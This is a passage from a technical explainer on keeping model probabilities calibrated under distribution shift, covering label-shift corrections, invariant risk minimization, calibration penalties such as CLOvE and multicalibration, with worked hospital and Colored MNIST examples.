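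*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that the estimate converges to the truth as the two samples grow, and bounds its error. The proof assumes that P(X | Y) is fixed, that every class in the target also occurs in the source, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. The model does not have to be calibrated or even very accurate, but a weak model makes the estimate noisy, because the calculation divides by the difference between the rates at which the model flags ill and healthy people. If the model flags 55% of the ill and 45% of the healthy, an error of 1 percentage point in the overall flagging rate becomes an error of 10 points in the prevalence.

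Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method, based on the EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm. It uses the probabilities themselves and repeats two steps:

1. Correct every target forecast with the odds formula, using the current guess of the prevalence. The first guess is the source prevalence.
2. Take the average of the corrected forecasts as the new guess.

At the hospital, the guess goes from 0.20 to 0.28, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.43, and settles at 0.50. It stops there because half the patients now have a forecast of 0.8 and half have 0.2, so the average forecast equals the guess. Each round makes the observed inputs more probable under the model. The log-likelihood is concave in the prevalence, so it has no separate lower peaks where the method could stop, although Saerens and colleagues warn that it might stop at a local maximum.

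EM needs P(X | Y) to be fixed, a reasonably large target sample, and source probabilities that are close to correct. The last requirement is the main difference from the confusion matrix, and it is a demanding one for modern neural networks, which are often overconfident. In the 2002 experiments, EM usually did better anyway. Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on three medical datasets with equal class sizes and tested them on samples in which one class made up 20%:

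| Dataset | EM estimate | Confusion matrix estimate | Accuracy uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with the true prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

A likelihood-ratio test can check whether the prevalence has changed. In simulated data, it detected every change and gave no false alarms.

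LaSCal goes one step further. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, take the ratio of new to old prevalence from an existing estimator and use it to work out the calibration error in the target, without any target labels. For each forecast level, they estimate

Among target cases that get a stated confidence of p, the proportion that are positive is

P_target(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = (prevalence ratio × share of source cases that are positive and get p) / (share of target cases that get p),

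where the prevalence ratio is the proportion of positive cases in the target divided by the proportion in the source.

In the lung example, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Ill patients with a forecast of 0.5 make up 16% of the source patients, and half of the target patients get that forecast, so the formula gives 2.5 × 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.8. The model's error at that forecast is therefore 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. LaSCal then sets the temperature to minimize the total estimated error.

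On Amazon reviews with one to five stars, LaSCal cut the average calibration error (summed over the classes and multiplied by 100) from 19.2 to 3.4. A version of EM that first calibrates the model on source data reached 3.1. On CIFAR-100, LaSCal scored 5.9, compared with 25.1 for the next best method, but Popordanoska and colleagues mention that it chose a much higher temperature there than related methods. A very high temperature pushes every forecast towards 1/100. Because the target had equal numbers of all 100 classes, forecasting 1/100 for every class would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help tell the classes apart. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from making the forecasts less sharp. In a two-class problem, a temperature can't change a forecast of 0.5, so LaSCal would detect the hospital's error but not repair it unless it used a more flexible correction. The error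 estimate also needs a lot of data, about 4,000 cases in one of their tests.

Newer methods mostly improve how class proportions are estimated, and still assume that P(X | Y) is the same in source and target. Jeong, An and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, handle streaming data and train a separate calibrated classifier just to estimate the class proportions. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also makes this assumption.

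### A new scanner that looks like an epidemic

These methods treat a change in the forecasts as a change in prevalence. Suppose the hospital has the same 20% prevalence as the screening centre, but its scanner produces shadows in 42.5% of healthy patients instead of 20%. The model then flags 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.425 × 0.8 = 50% of patients, as before, and the confusion matrix method again estimates a prevalence of 50%. The correction raises the forecast for a patient with a shadow from 0.5 to 0.8. The correct forecast is 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.32, which is closer to the uncorrected forecast than to the corrected one.

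Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment is different. The solution is to calibrate the measurements, since reweighting the data doesn't help. A change of definition can cause the same confusion. When doctors moved from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, both the set of patients counted as having sepsis and the typical case changed.

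With only two possible forecasts, the data can't show whether anything besides the prevalence has changed, because there is one equation for one unknown, the new prevalence, and it nearly always has a solution. A model with many forecast levels can be partly checked. If only the prevalence has changed, the distribution of forecasts in the target data must be a mixture of the source distributions for ill and healthy patients. If no mixture fits, something other than the prevalence has changed. A good fit doesn't prove that nothing else has, so a small labelled sample is still useful.

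Most tests of these corrections don't cover cases where P(X | Y) changes. Saerens and colleagues and Godau and colleagues created their shifts by leaving out cases of some classes, which keeps P(X | Y) fixed. Popordanoska and colleagues did the same in their main experiments, but they also tested on wildlife cameras in new locations and reviews by new users, where the inputs changed too. LaSCal still did better there than temperature scaling fitted on source data.

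### When the prevalence changes through a measured cause

A change in prevalence does not always break calibration. Suppose the lung disease comes from dust at work, and affects half of the people exposed to dust and 10% of everyone else. If a quarter of the screening centre's patients have been exposed, 20% of its patients are ill. If the hospital serves a mine and all of its patients have been exposed, 50% are ill. The graph is

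E → exposure → illness → shadow

A patient's odds of illness are the likelihood ratio of the scan times the odds of illness given exposure status, and neither depends on E. A model that uses both inputs correctly therefore gives probabilities of illness that are right in both places: 0.8 for exposed patients with a shadow on the scan and 0.2 for those without, and 0.31 for unexposed patients with a shadow and 0.03 for those without.

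Applying the prevalence correction to this model would wrongly raise the 0.8 to 0.94, because it would count the extra exposure a second time. The correction's assumption fails here because the inputs now include exposure, which is more common among the hospital's ill patients than among the screening centre's. If the hospital's patients are also sicker for some other reason, each exposure group needs its own correction.

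Van Amsterdam suggests that developers can make models more robust by using only causes or only effects of the outcome as inputs, where possible. The dust example shows that a mixture can also work well if the shift occurs entirely through causes included in the model's inputs and the model has learned their effect correctly. If the developers leave exposure out, the model needs the correction again.

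### Screening, general practice and hospital

Van Amsterdam compared the two directions in a simulation with three settings. For diagnosis, the prevalence was 0.2 in screening, 1/3 in general practice and 0.5 in hospital. Each patient had one measurement, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 1 for ill ones. For prognosis, he drew each patient's risk from a distribution that differed between settings and made the measurement a fixed function of the risk. He trained a diagnostic model and a prognostic model in each setting and tested each model in all three.

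The diagnostic models kept the same AUC in every setting (0.76 in theory) but lost their calibration when moved to a new one. Prevalence rises from 0.2 in screening to 0.5 in hospital, so after that move a reported probability of 0.5 should again have been 0.8. The prognostic models stayed calibrated, but their AUC changed. Like the simulation of cognitive impairment, this illustrates the theory but can't test it.

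He tested this on real models from a public registry of prediction models for cardiovascular disease, using 1,170 validations of 342 models that had an AUC reported in both the original study and a later one. He measured the relative change in AUC as (new AUC − old AUC) / (old AUC − 0.5), so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as a loss of 20%. If diagnostic models predict from effects and prognostic models predict from causes, the relative change should vary more for prognostic models. Its variance was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

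The result is in the direction the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. Only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, with 16 validations between them, so a few unusual ones could change the result a lot. The diagnostic models may also have been validated in settings closer to their original ones than the prognostic models were. The registry had no usable calibration data, so the more important half of the prediction, that diagnostic models lose their calibration and prognostic ones keep it, remains untested there. Van Amsterdam himself says treating all diagnosis as prediction from effects may be too crude, since many diagnostic models include causes such as age.

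Van Amsterdam argues that if a model's AUC and calibration are both the same at a second hospital, the two hospitals were not meaningfully different, so the model hasn't faced a real test. He sees better evidence of robustness when one measure changes and the other stays the same, because then the environment did change and the model responded as the theory predicts.

The argument is sound as a warning against easy tests, but "shows" is too strong. Van Amsterdam notes that in the causal direction, two changes in the patients' risks can cancel out and leave the AUC unchanged. The dust model also stays calibrated through a large change in prevalence. Comparing the patients directly is easier than inferring from the model's performance that they are alike. A stable AUC with changed calibration also doesn't always indicate a prevalence shift. If a laboratory machine reads 10% too high on a model's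 only input, the ranking of patients stays the same but the probabilities become wrong. A stricter check is to apply the prevalence correction and see whether calibration returns.

### Sensitivity and specificity in practice

A test's sensitivity and specificity tend to change with prevalence, although doctors often treat them as fixed. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which had a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence.

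The test probably gets worse because the kinds of ill and healthy patients differ between settings, not because of the prevalence itself. Hospitals where more patients have the disease also tend to see it at a later stage, when it is easier to detect, and their patients without it tend to have other conditions that resemble it. The same article gives the example of an exercise test for coronary artery disease, where a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 3.8 in patients with high blood pressure and 17.0 in those with lower blood pressure. For a patient with a prior probability of 0.2, a positive result raises the probability of disease to 0.49 in the first group and 0.81 in the second.

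In the lung example, suppose specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.7 as prevalence rises from 20% to 50%, which is within the range the review found. The model then flags 55% of the hospital's patients, and the confusion matrix method estimates a prevalence of 58%. The corrected forecast for a patient with a shadow is 0.85. The right probability is 0.73, so the correction overshoots but is still closer than the original forecast of 0.5.

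Trust in the correction should therefore depend on how much has changed besides the prevalence. Butler and colleagues write that shifts in healthcare affect several parts of the distribution at once more often than not, and the EM correction has also failed on language tasks. The correction is safest when the prevalence changed for a known reason that has little to do with how cases look, such as when developers deliberately balanced the training data.

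## Calibration in several environments as a test for unstable features

The prevalence correction only works if you know what kind of change occurred. With data from several environments, you can use calibration to test whether a model relies on something unstable. In the two-hospital example, a forecast of 0.9 meant 85% in one hospital and 95% in the other, and that mismatch is a warning sign. Wald and colleagues developed this idea into a definition of invariance, two theorems and a training method.

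Their lung cancer graph contains causes of the outcome (smoking), stable effects (a visible infection) and spurious effects (the technician's mark), with no hidden variables and no arrow from the environment E to the outcome Y. Nobody has to sort the inputs into these types in advance. This matters for images, where the inputs are just pixels.

### From calibration to invariance

Wald and colleagues call a model f invariant if each forecast goes with the same frequency of the outcome in every training environment:

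E[Y | f(X) = p, E = e] = E[Y | f(X) = p, E = e′]

for every forecast p and every two training environments e and e′ in which it occurs. A model that is calibrated in every environment is invariant, since both sides equal p. An invariant model doesn't have to be calibrated. If 80% of the patients given 0.9 are ill in both hospitals, the model is invariant but overconfident.

Their Lemma 1 shows that such a model is easy to repair. If f is invariant, a single map g makes g(f(X)) calibrated in all the training environments without raising the squared error in any of them. To prove it, let g(p) be the frequency of the outcome among cases with forecast p. Invariance makes this frequency the same in every environment, so one map is enough, and the frequency is the forecast with the lowest average squared error for those cases. In the example, g turns 0.9 into 0.8. If the frequency were 85% in one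 hospital and 95% in the other, f would not be invariant, and any number that g assigned would be wrong in at least one of them.

The lemma covers only the training environments and, by averaging, any mixture of them. A constant forecast also passes the test if the outcome is equally common in every environment, so the test must be paired with some accuracy requirement.

### A digit and its colour

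In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a test case called Colored MNIST from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They labelled each image by whether the digit was 5 or higher, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so even a perfect digit classifier would match the labels only 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in another and only 10% in the test environment.

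*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduced the problem to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. Each bit points to a positive or a negative label, and the two labels are equally common. If both bits point to positive in the first training environment, the probability of a positive label is 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.96. The table gives the other cases and the forecasts of a model that fits the pooled training data perfectly.

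| Digit | Colour | Pooled model's forecast | Truth, first training environment | Truth, second training environment | Truth, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| + | − | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| − | + | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| − | − | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The pooled model is calibrated on the pooled data. Its ECE is 0.04 in each training environment and 0.64 in the test environment, where it gets 90% of the labels wrong. A small disagreement between the training environments can therefore be the only warning of a large failure. This disagreement can also be hard to detect, because you need about 250 cases with that forecast from each environment for the difference between 0.96 and 0.92 to reach two standard errors.

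A model that uses only the digit forecasts 0.75 or 0.25 and is calibrated in all three environments, but it isn't pointwise correct in any of them. In the test environment, 30% of the images with a positive digit also have a positive colour and a true probability of 0.25, while the other 70% have a true probability of 0.96, and these average to 0.75. The digit model's Brier score is 0.19 in every environment. The pooled model scores 0.11 on the training data but 0.49 in the test environment, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5.

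Kamath and colleagues prove that for any two training environments with different colour frequencies, the only invariant models are the digit model and the constant forecast of 0.5. The digit model has the lower loss, so two such environments are enough to identify it.

### How many environments are enough

Two environments are not always enough. Suppose half the patients in every hospital are ill, and a model has one stable and one spurious input. Both have normal distributions among the ill and among the healthy, and they are independent given the outcome. The stable input averages 1 among the ill and −1 among the healthy, with a variance of 1. The spurious input differs between hospitals:

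| Hospital | Average among the ill | Average among the healthy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Second | 0.8 | −0.8 | 3 |
| Third | −2 | 2 | 2 |

A model can be perfectly calibrated in the first two hospitals and still use the spurious input. One such model computes the weighted sum s = 0.8 × stable + 0.4 × spurious and reports 2s as the log-odds of illness. If s averages a among the ill and −a among the healthy, with variance V in both groups, the true log-odds are 2as/V. In the first hospital a and V are both 0.96, and in the second they are both 1.12, so the true log-odds equal 2s in both. In the third hospital a is 0, so half of the patients are ill at every predicted probability, including 0.9.

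The model was calibrated at the first two hospitals because a/V was the same in both. A model that relies on one spurious input can be calibrated at every hospital only if the hospitals' pairs of variance and average (among the ill) lie on a straight line. This is always true of two hospitals but usually not of three.

The first theorem of Wald and colleagues generalizes this to d spurious inputs. All the inputs are effects of the outcome and have normal distributions given the outcome, and the model applies a fixed invertible function to a weighted sum of them. If the model is calibrated in more than 2d environments in general position, it gives every spurious input a weight of zero and is also calibrated in every other environment of this kind. General position means that for every nonzero vector x with d entries, the vectors (Σᵢx + μᵢ, 1) span d + 1 dimensions, where μᵢ and Σᵢ set the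 means and the covariance matrix of the spurious inputs in environment i. This fails only in coincidental cases, like points on a line, which have measure zero.

The theorem also assumes that the frequency of the outcome is the same in every environment. This assumption is necessary because the inputs are all effects of the outcome, and no imperfect model based only on effects can stay calibrated when that frequency changes.

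In the second theorem, the average outcome can vary across environments because its causes vary. The outcome is now a number equal to a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and the remaining inputs are spurious effects of the outcome. With c causes and d spurious effects, a linear model calibrated in more than max(c + 2, d) environments must give each cause its true weight and each spurious effect a weight of zero, again excluding some exceptional cases. In both theorems, the environment never directly affects the outcome.

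These conditions are hard to meet. One dataset that Wald and colleagues later used has images from four training hospitals, which is enough for only one spurious input under the first theorem. The theorems also assume linear models and unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues treat them more as motivation than as a full justification. Arjovsky and colleagues have a similar guarantee for their own method. It also requires more environments as the number of features grows, although two were enough in their experiments.

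The number of training environments needed depends on how smoothly the environments vary. Kamath and colleagues consider environments controlled by a parameter, such as the share of images with a matching colour. If the numbers of possible inputs and outcomes are finite and every probability is an analytic function of the parameter (a function so smooth that its values on any small interval determine it completely), then almost any two training environments are enough to identify the models that are invariant in every environment. If the probabilities are only continuous functions, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because a relation that is stable in all of them can change just outside their range.

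### Invariant risk minimization and its shortcut

Arjovsky and colleagues had created Colored MNIST to test invariant risk minimization (IRM), the best-known method for learning invariant models. IRM splits a model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

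minimize Σₑ R_e(w ∘ Φ), with w the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

Under squared error or log loss, the best classifier outputs the average outcome given the features. The constraint therefore requires that average to be the same in every environment. If the only feature is the model's own forecast, this is the invariance condition in Lemma 1.

The constraint is hard to impose, because each candidate Φ requires a separate optimization in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1 and adds a penalty:

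minimize Σₑ [R_e(Φ) + λ × (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The IRMv1 penalty is zero if multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss in any training environment. Under log loss the outputs are log-odds, so this means that temperature scaling can't improve the model in any of them. Calibration is much stricter because the forecasts have to be right at every level. IRMv1 imposes only one equation per environment, so errors at different levels can cancel.

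With the original Colored MNIST numbers, this does no harm. Kamath and colleagues show that under squared loss and a very large λ, IRMv1 arrives at the digit model. But it fails if the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time and the colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. When the digit is positive, the digit model predicts 0.9, but IRMv1's solution predicts 0.98 if the colour is also positive and 0.65 if it is not. The true probabilities in the two environments are 0.97 and 0.96 in the first case and 0.69 and 0.75 in the second. The solution is overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second, and the two errors cancel in the penalty. The digit model also has a penalty of zero, but IRMv1 selects the other solution because its training loss is lower.

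When the colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the IRMv1 solution has a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.14 for ordinary training and 0.09 for the digit model. So IRMv1 made the model depend more on the colour than ordinary training did. Adding training environments doesn't change the solution as long as the colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each. Under log loss, a similar failure occurs when the digit agrees with the label 95% of the time and the colour agrees with it 90% and 80% of the time in the training environments.

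The method is also fragile when data are limited. In another example, Kamath and colleagues shifted the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate random sampling. With the penalty as a strict constraint, the method then produced a constant forecast instead of the digit model.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, under mild conditions in a linear setting, a model that uses only spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint with a lower training loss than the best invariant model. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), one way of training IRMv1 gave training and test log losses of 0.69 on two versions of Colored MNIST. Forecasting 0.5 for every image gives the same loss (the natural logarithm of 2), so the model had probably learned nothing. The oracle in the same comparison had test losses of 0.58 and 0.24.

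Even perfect invariance isn't enough to determine which model to use. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two inputs, where a model based on either one is calibrated in every environment. The model based on the second input has the lower loss in all the training environments. In other environments, that input is more often 0, which makes the model forecast 0.5. The model is still calibrated there, but its forecasts are less sharp, and its loss rises above the other model's.

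### Penalizing miscalibration directly

Wald and colleagues replace the IRMv1 penalty with one that measures calibration itself, called CLOvE (calibration loss over environments). For each case i, let qᵢ be the model's confidence in the class it predicts, and let cᵢ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it's wrong. In an environment with m cases, the penalty is

(1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − qᵢ)(cⱼ − qⱼ) k(qᵢ, qⱼ),

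where the kernel k is large for two cases with similar confidence and small for two with very different confidence. If every case has a confidence of 0.9 and 80% of the predictions are right, k is the same for all pairs. With k = 1, the penalty is then (0.8 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If 90% are right, the positive and negative terms cancel and the penalty is 0. CLOvE adds up the penalties of all the training environments, multiplies the total by a weight λ and adds it to the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss is still necessary, because a constant forecast can bring the penalty to zero.

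IRMv1 fails in a two-bit example with two training environments. Among models that treat the two labels symmetrically, only the digit model and the constant forecast have a CLOvE penalty of zero in both environments, so training with CLOvE leads to the digit model.

A penalty of zero means that the model's confidence is calibrated, but not necessarily its probabilities, although Wald and colleagues state that the penalty is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives half of the patients a 0.9 probability of being ill and the other half 0.1, and that 80% of the first half and none of the second are ill. The model's confidence in its prediction is 0.9 for every patient, and 90% of the predictions are right, so the penalty is zero even though both probabilities are wrong by 0.1.

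A cheaper option is to leave the model alone and correct its forecasts afterwards. Isotonic regression fits a map from old forecasts to new ones that never reverses their order, and it chooses the map with the lowest squared error. The "naive" version fits this map to data pooled from all the environments. The "robust" version minimizes the squared error in whichever environment has the largest one:

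minimize over z: maxₑ (1/Nₑ) Σᵢ (z(fₑ,ᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where fₑ,ᵢ is the model's forecast for case i in environment e, Nₑ is the number of cases there, and z is the map.

This has two limitations. First, the environment with the largest error may simply have outcomes that are harder to predict. In the two-bit example from the table, the second training environment has the larger error because the colour is less reliable there, so the robust version fits only that environment. Arjovsky and colleagues had already shown that minimizing the worst training error amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the training errors, and that this won't discover an invariant model. Second, the map can't remove the influence of a spurious feature on the forecasts. The pooled model gives 0.65 to a negative digit with a positive colour and 0.35 to a positive digit with a negative colour. The digit model ranks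 these two cases the other way round, so no order-preserving map can turn the pooled model's forecasts into the digit model's. The only such map that calibrates the pooled model in both training environments sends every forecast to 0.5.

### Results on digits, satellite images and tissue samples

In the original Colored MNIST experiment, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a model that saw the images without colour. But Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues had used the test environment to choose the settings for IRMv1. The model that Kamath and colleagues would have chosen from the training environments alone had a notably higher test loss than a constant forecast.

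Choosing between trained models is therefore a large part of the problem. Wald and colleagues suggest setting a minimum accuracy and then taking the model with the lowest average ECE over the training environments. They trained 300 models on Colored MNIST, 100 each with ordinary training, IRMv1 and CLOvE. Average ECE had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the test environment, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. The model chosen by accuracy in the training environments had a test accuracy of 11%, while the one chosen by ECE had about 65%. However, the second result required a minimum accuracy below 75%, when some models reached 85% in the training environments. Someone who didn't know the test accuracy would have to give up those 10 points based on a calibration measure.

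When used for training, CLOvE found models close to the best invariant one on the original Colored MNIST, but in fewer runs than IRMv1 did. It did better in a version where IRMv1 can fail, in which colour was the stable feature (95% agreement with the label) and the digit was spurious. When the digit was stable and colour was spurious, the networks misread digits about as often as the 5% noise in the labels, which made the exact invariant model difficult to find.

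Wald and colleagues also used WILDS, a collection of datasets with real shifts between environments. The table shows their scores, averaged over four runs, for models that started from ordinary training.

| Dataset | Accuracy measured | Original model | Naive isotonic regression | Robust isotonic regression | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW (land use in satellite images) | Worst region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
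| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue images) | New hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | Average over groups | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

CLOvE did not apply to a fourth dataset, where the task is to predict a wealth index from satellite images, because the index is a number. Robust isotonic regression only slightly raised the original model's correlation between predicted and actual wealth, from 0.832 to 0.834.

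All these numbers measure how well the models predict in new environments, not how well calibrated they are there. Wald and colleagues show that on Camelyon17, models with a lower ECE in the training hospitals tended to be more accurate in the new one. But a doctor in the new hospital would need to know whether forecasts of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time there, and the main tables don't show this.

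The accuracy gains are also hard to attribute to calibration across environments. On CivilComments, 13 of the 17 points came from naive isotonic regression, which ignores the environments. Isotonic regression can raise the accuracy of a yes-or-no model by moving some forecasts across 0.5, so part of the gain may come from a better threshold. For CivilComments models first trained with IRM, CLOvE did slightly worse than naive isotonic regression (68.5% against 69.0%). On Camelyon17, the original model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points across the four runs, more than its 9-point gain from CLOvE.

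CLOvE had its largest gain over naive isotonic regression on FMoW, but there it also had a data advantage. It retrained the network's top layers on validation images from 2013 to 2016, while the original model was trained on images from 2002 to 2013. The test images were from 2016 to 2018. A fairer comparison would retrain the same layers on the same images without the calibration penalty, but the tables don't include one. Wald and colleagues also split the data differently than usual so that the validation sets would cover several environments. On Camelyon17 they trained on four hospitals instead of the usual three, so their scores aren't directly comparable with other published scores.

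### Calibration measured in the new environment

Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, measured calibration in new environments. They compared ordinary training with IRMv1 and four other approximations of IRM, but did not include CLOvE. On Colored MNIST, models trained with IRMv1 or any of three other approximations were about equally well calibrated in the training and test environments, while models trained the ordinary way were worse calibrated in the test environment. Increasing the weight of the IRMv1 penalty also improved calibration in the test environment.

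The results were different on three other datasets, where the environments differed in digit rotation, picture style (photos, cartoons, sketches or art) or the photo collection the images came from. Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training early so that all the methods had similar accuracy, and calculated how much the ECE varied between environments. The table shows the averages over the three datasets. IB-IRM adds a penalty on the variance of the extracted features, and IRM Game trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages them.

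| Method | Accuracy in the new environment | Variance of the ECE across environments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.4% | 13.4 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1% | 31.1 |
| IB-IRM | 76.8% | 9.4 |
| IRM Game | 76.7% | 9.2 |

By this measure, IRMv1 made calibration less consistent than ordinary training did, mostly because of the photo collections, where its variance was 66, compared with 18 for ordinary training. Yoshida and Naganuma recommend IB-IRM and say its variance was the smallest, but IRM Game's average variance for the ECE was slightly lower. IB-IRM did better than ordinary training on two of the three datasets and slightly worse on the pictures in different styles (22.1 against 19.9). Yoshida and Naganuma suggest that IB-IRM's extra penalty prevents overconfidence by keeping the model relatively simple. If so, some of the improvement could come from more cautious forecasts rather than more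 stable features.

An equal ECE in every environment is weaker evidence of invariance than it looks, because the ECE ignores the direction of errors. In the two-hospital example, the absolute error at a forecast of 0.9 is 0.05 in both hospitals, so its variance across hospitals is zero. The pooled model in the two-bit example has the same ECE in both training environments, even though it's underconfident in one and overconfident in the other. Yoshida and Naganuma avoid this problem by assuming that models are overconfident everywhere. Neural networks often are, but it's safer to compare the observed frequencies at each forecast level across environments.

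Arjovsky and colleagues offer a possible reason why IRM might help less with ordinary photographs. If people label photographs by looking at them, the image causes the label and P(Y | X) may already be stable, so ordinary training on varied data has a good chance of working. In Colored MNIST, the colour was added after the label and depends on it, so the model has to cope with a relationship between colour and label that changes across environments.

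### When a model fits its training data perfectly

Any method that looks for invariance in training data faces a further problem, because large neural networks can often fit every label in that data. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Malign Overfitting*, using a simple model with two equally common labels, y = 1 and y = −1. The inputs have a normal distribution with mean y(μ_c + θμ_s), where μ_c is a stable signal, μ_s is a spurious one at right angles to it, and θ is a number between −1 and 1 that differs between environments. In this setting, a linear model must ignore the spurious signal to be calibrated in both training environments. Several other definitions of invariance also require this.

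They prove that for some signal strengths and a large enough number of inputs, three things are true, each with a probability of at least 99%:

- A suitable method finds a model with an error as low as you like for every θ.
- Some models fit all the training data with a positive margin, which means that every training case is some distance from the boundary between the two labels.
- Any model that a learning method finds and that fits the data with such a margin is wrong at least half the time for some θ.

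The last result holds even though an invariant model fits all the data. With so many inputs, no method can reliably distinguish it from the other models that fit.

In the proof, almost everything a model can learn about the two signals comes from weighted combinations of the training cases. To fit all the training cases with a margin, the model has to give a certain amount of weight to those from the first environment, where the spurious signal has its full strength (θ = 1). If the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the stable one, the model depends on it at least as much as on the stable one. In an environment where the spurious signal is reversed, it cancels or outweighs the stable signal.

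A calibration penalty on the training data wouldn't reveal that a model relies on unstable features. If the model gives nearly 100% confidence to the correct label of every training case, its measured calibration error is close to zero in every training environment, whichever features it uses.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't show that every large network is one. In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from another, IRMv1 and similar methods did better than ordinary training when there were few inputs. As the number of inputs grew, these methods began to fit the training data perfectly and their advantage faded.

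The method in the first result avoids the problem by working in two stages. It trains a separate model for each environment on half of the data, then combines the two models' outputs using two weights, chosen on the other half under an invariance constraint. With only two weights, the second stage can't memorize the data. Wald, Yona and colleagues tested a version of this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photos on land and water backgrounds. They wanted the model to miss the same share of positive cases on both backgrounds. An ordinary penalty on the difference stopped working at about 1,000 features, when the model began to fit all the training data. In their two-stage version, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

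CLOvE was not tested. In the WILDS experiments, it already resembled a two-stage method, since it adjusted only the top layers of a trained network and used held-out data. But those layers formed a small neural network with far more than two weights, so they could still memorize some of the held-out cases.

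## How many shifts one predictor can withstand

Checking calibration in several environments can reveal that a predictor relies on something unstable. Multicalibration identifies other environments in which a given predictor would stay calibrated, because calibration under a particular weighting of the source data is the same as calibration in the environment that the weighting describes.

### From groups to weights

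Multicalibration began as a fairness condition. Earlier work had required calibration within each of several separate groups, and multicalibration extended this to large collections of overlapping groups (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, *HappyMap*, 2023).

The general definition uses weights instead of groups. A predictor f is multicalibrated for a family of weight functions if

E[h(X)(Y − p) | f(X) = p] = 0

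for every weight function h in the family and every forecast p. If h is 1 for everyone, this is ordinary calibration. If h is 1 for women and 0 for men, it is calibration among women. Other weights describe populations in which some kinds of cases are more common than in the source.

Under covariate shift, the target is such a population, and its weights are the density ratio w. For each forecast p,

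E_target[Y − p | f(X) = p] = E_source[w(X)(Y − p) | f(X) = p] / E_source[w(X) | f(X) = p].

If the family contains w, the numerator is zero and the predictor is calibrated in the target. You don't need any target data to build such a predictor, but P(Y | X) must be the same in the source and the target, and every input that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source.

In the earlier example of two equally large groups with risks of 0.2 and 0.8, the constant forecast of 0.5 fails this test when the second group grows to 90% of the population. Forecasting each group's own risk passes the test for any weights that depend only on the group.

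Now suppose that each group has two equal halves that the model doesn't distinguish, with risks of 0.1 and 0.3 in the first group and 0.7 and 0.9 in the second. The forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 are wrong for every person, but they stay calibrated however the sizes of the two groups change. They stop being calibrated if the riskier half of each group grows to 90% of it, because the true frequencies are then 0.28 and 0.88. Multicalibration is therefore a weaker requirement than pointwise correctness, and it covers only the shifts in its family.

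### One predictor for many targets

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Universal adaptability* to estimate the average outcome in new populations. The usual method, importance weighting, needs new weights for every target. Kim and colleagues instead fit one predictor on the source and averaged its predictions over each target's inputs. If the family contains the target's density ratio, this estimate differs from the true average by at most α, the tolerance to which the predictor is multicalibrated. If the family contains only an approximation to the ratio, the bound grows with the approximation error.

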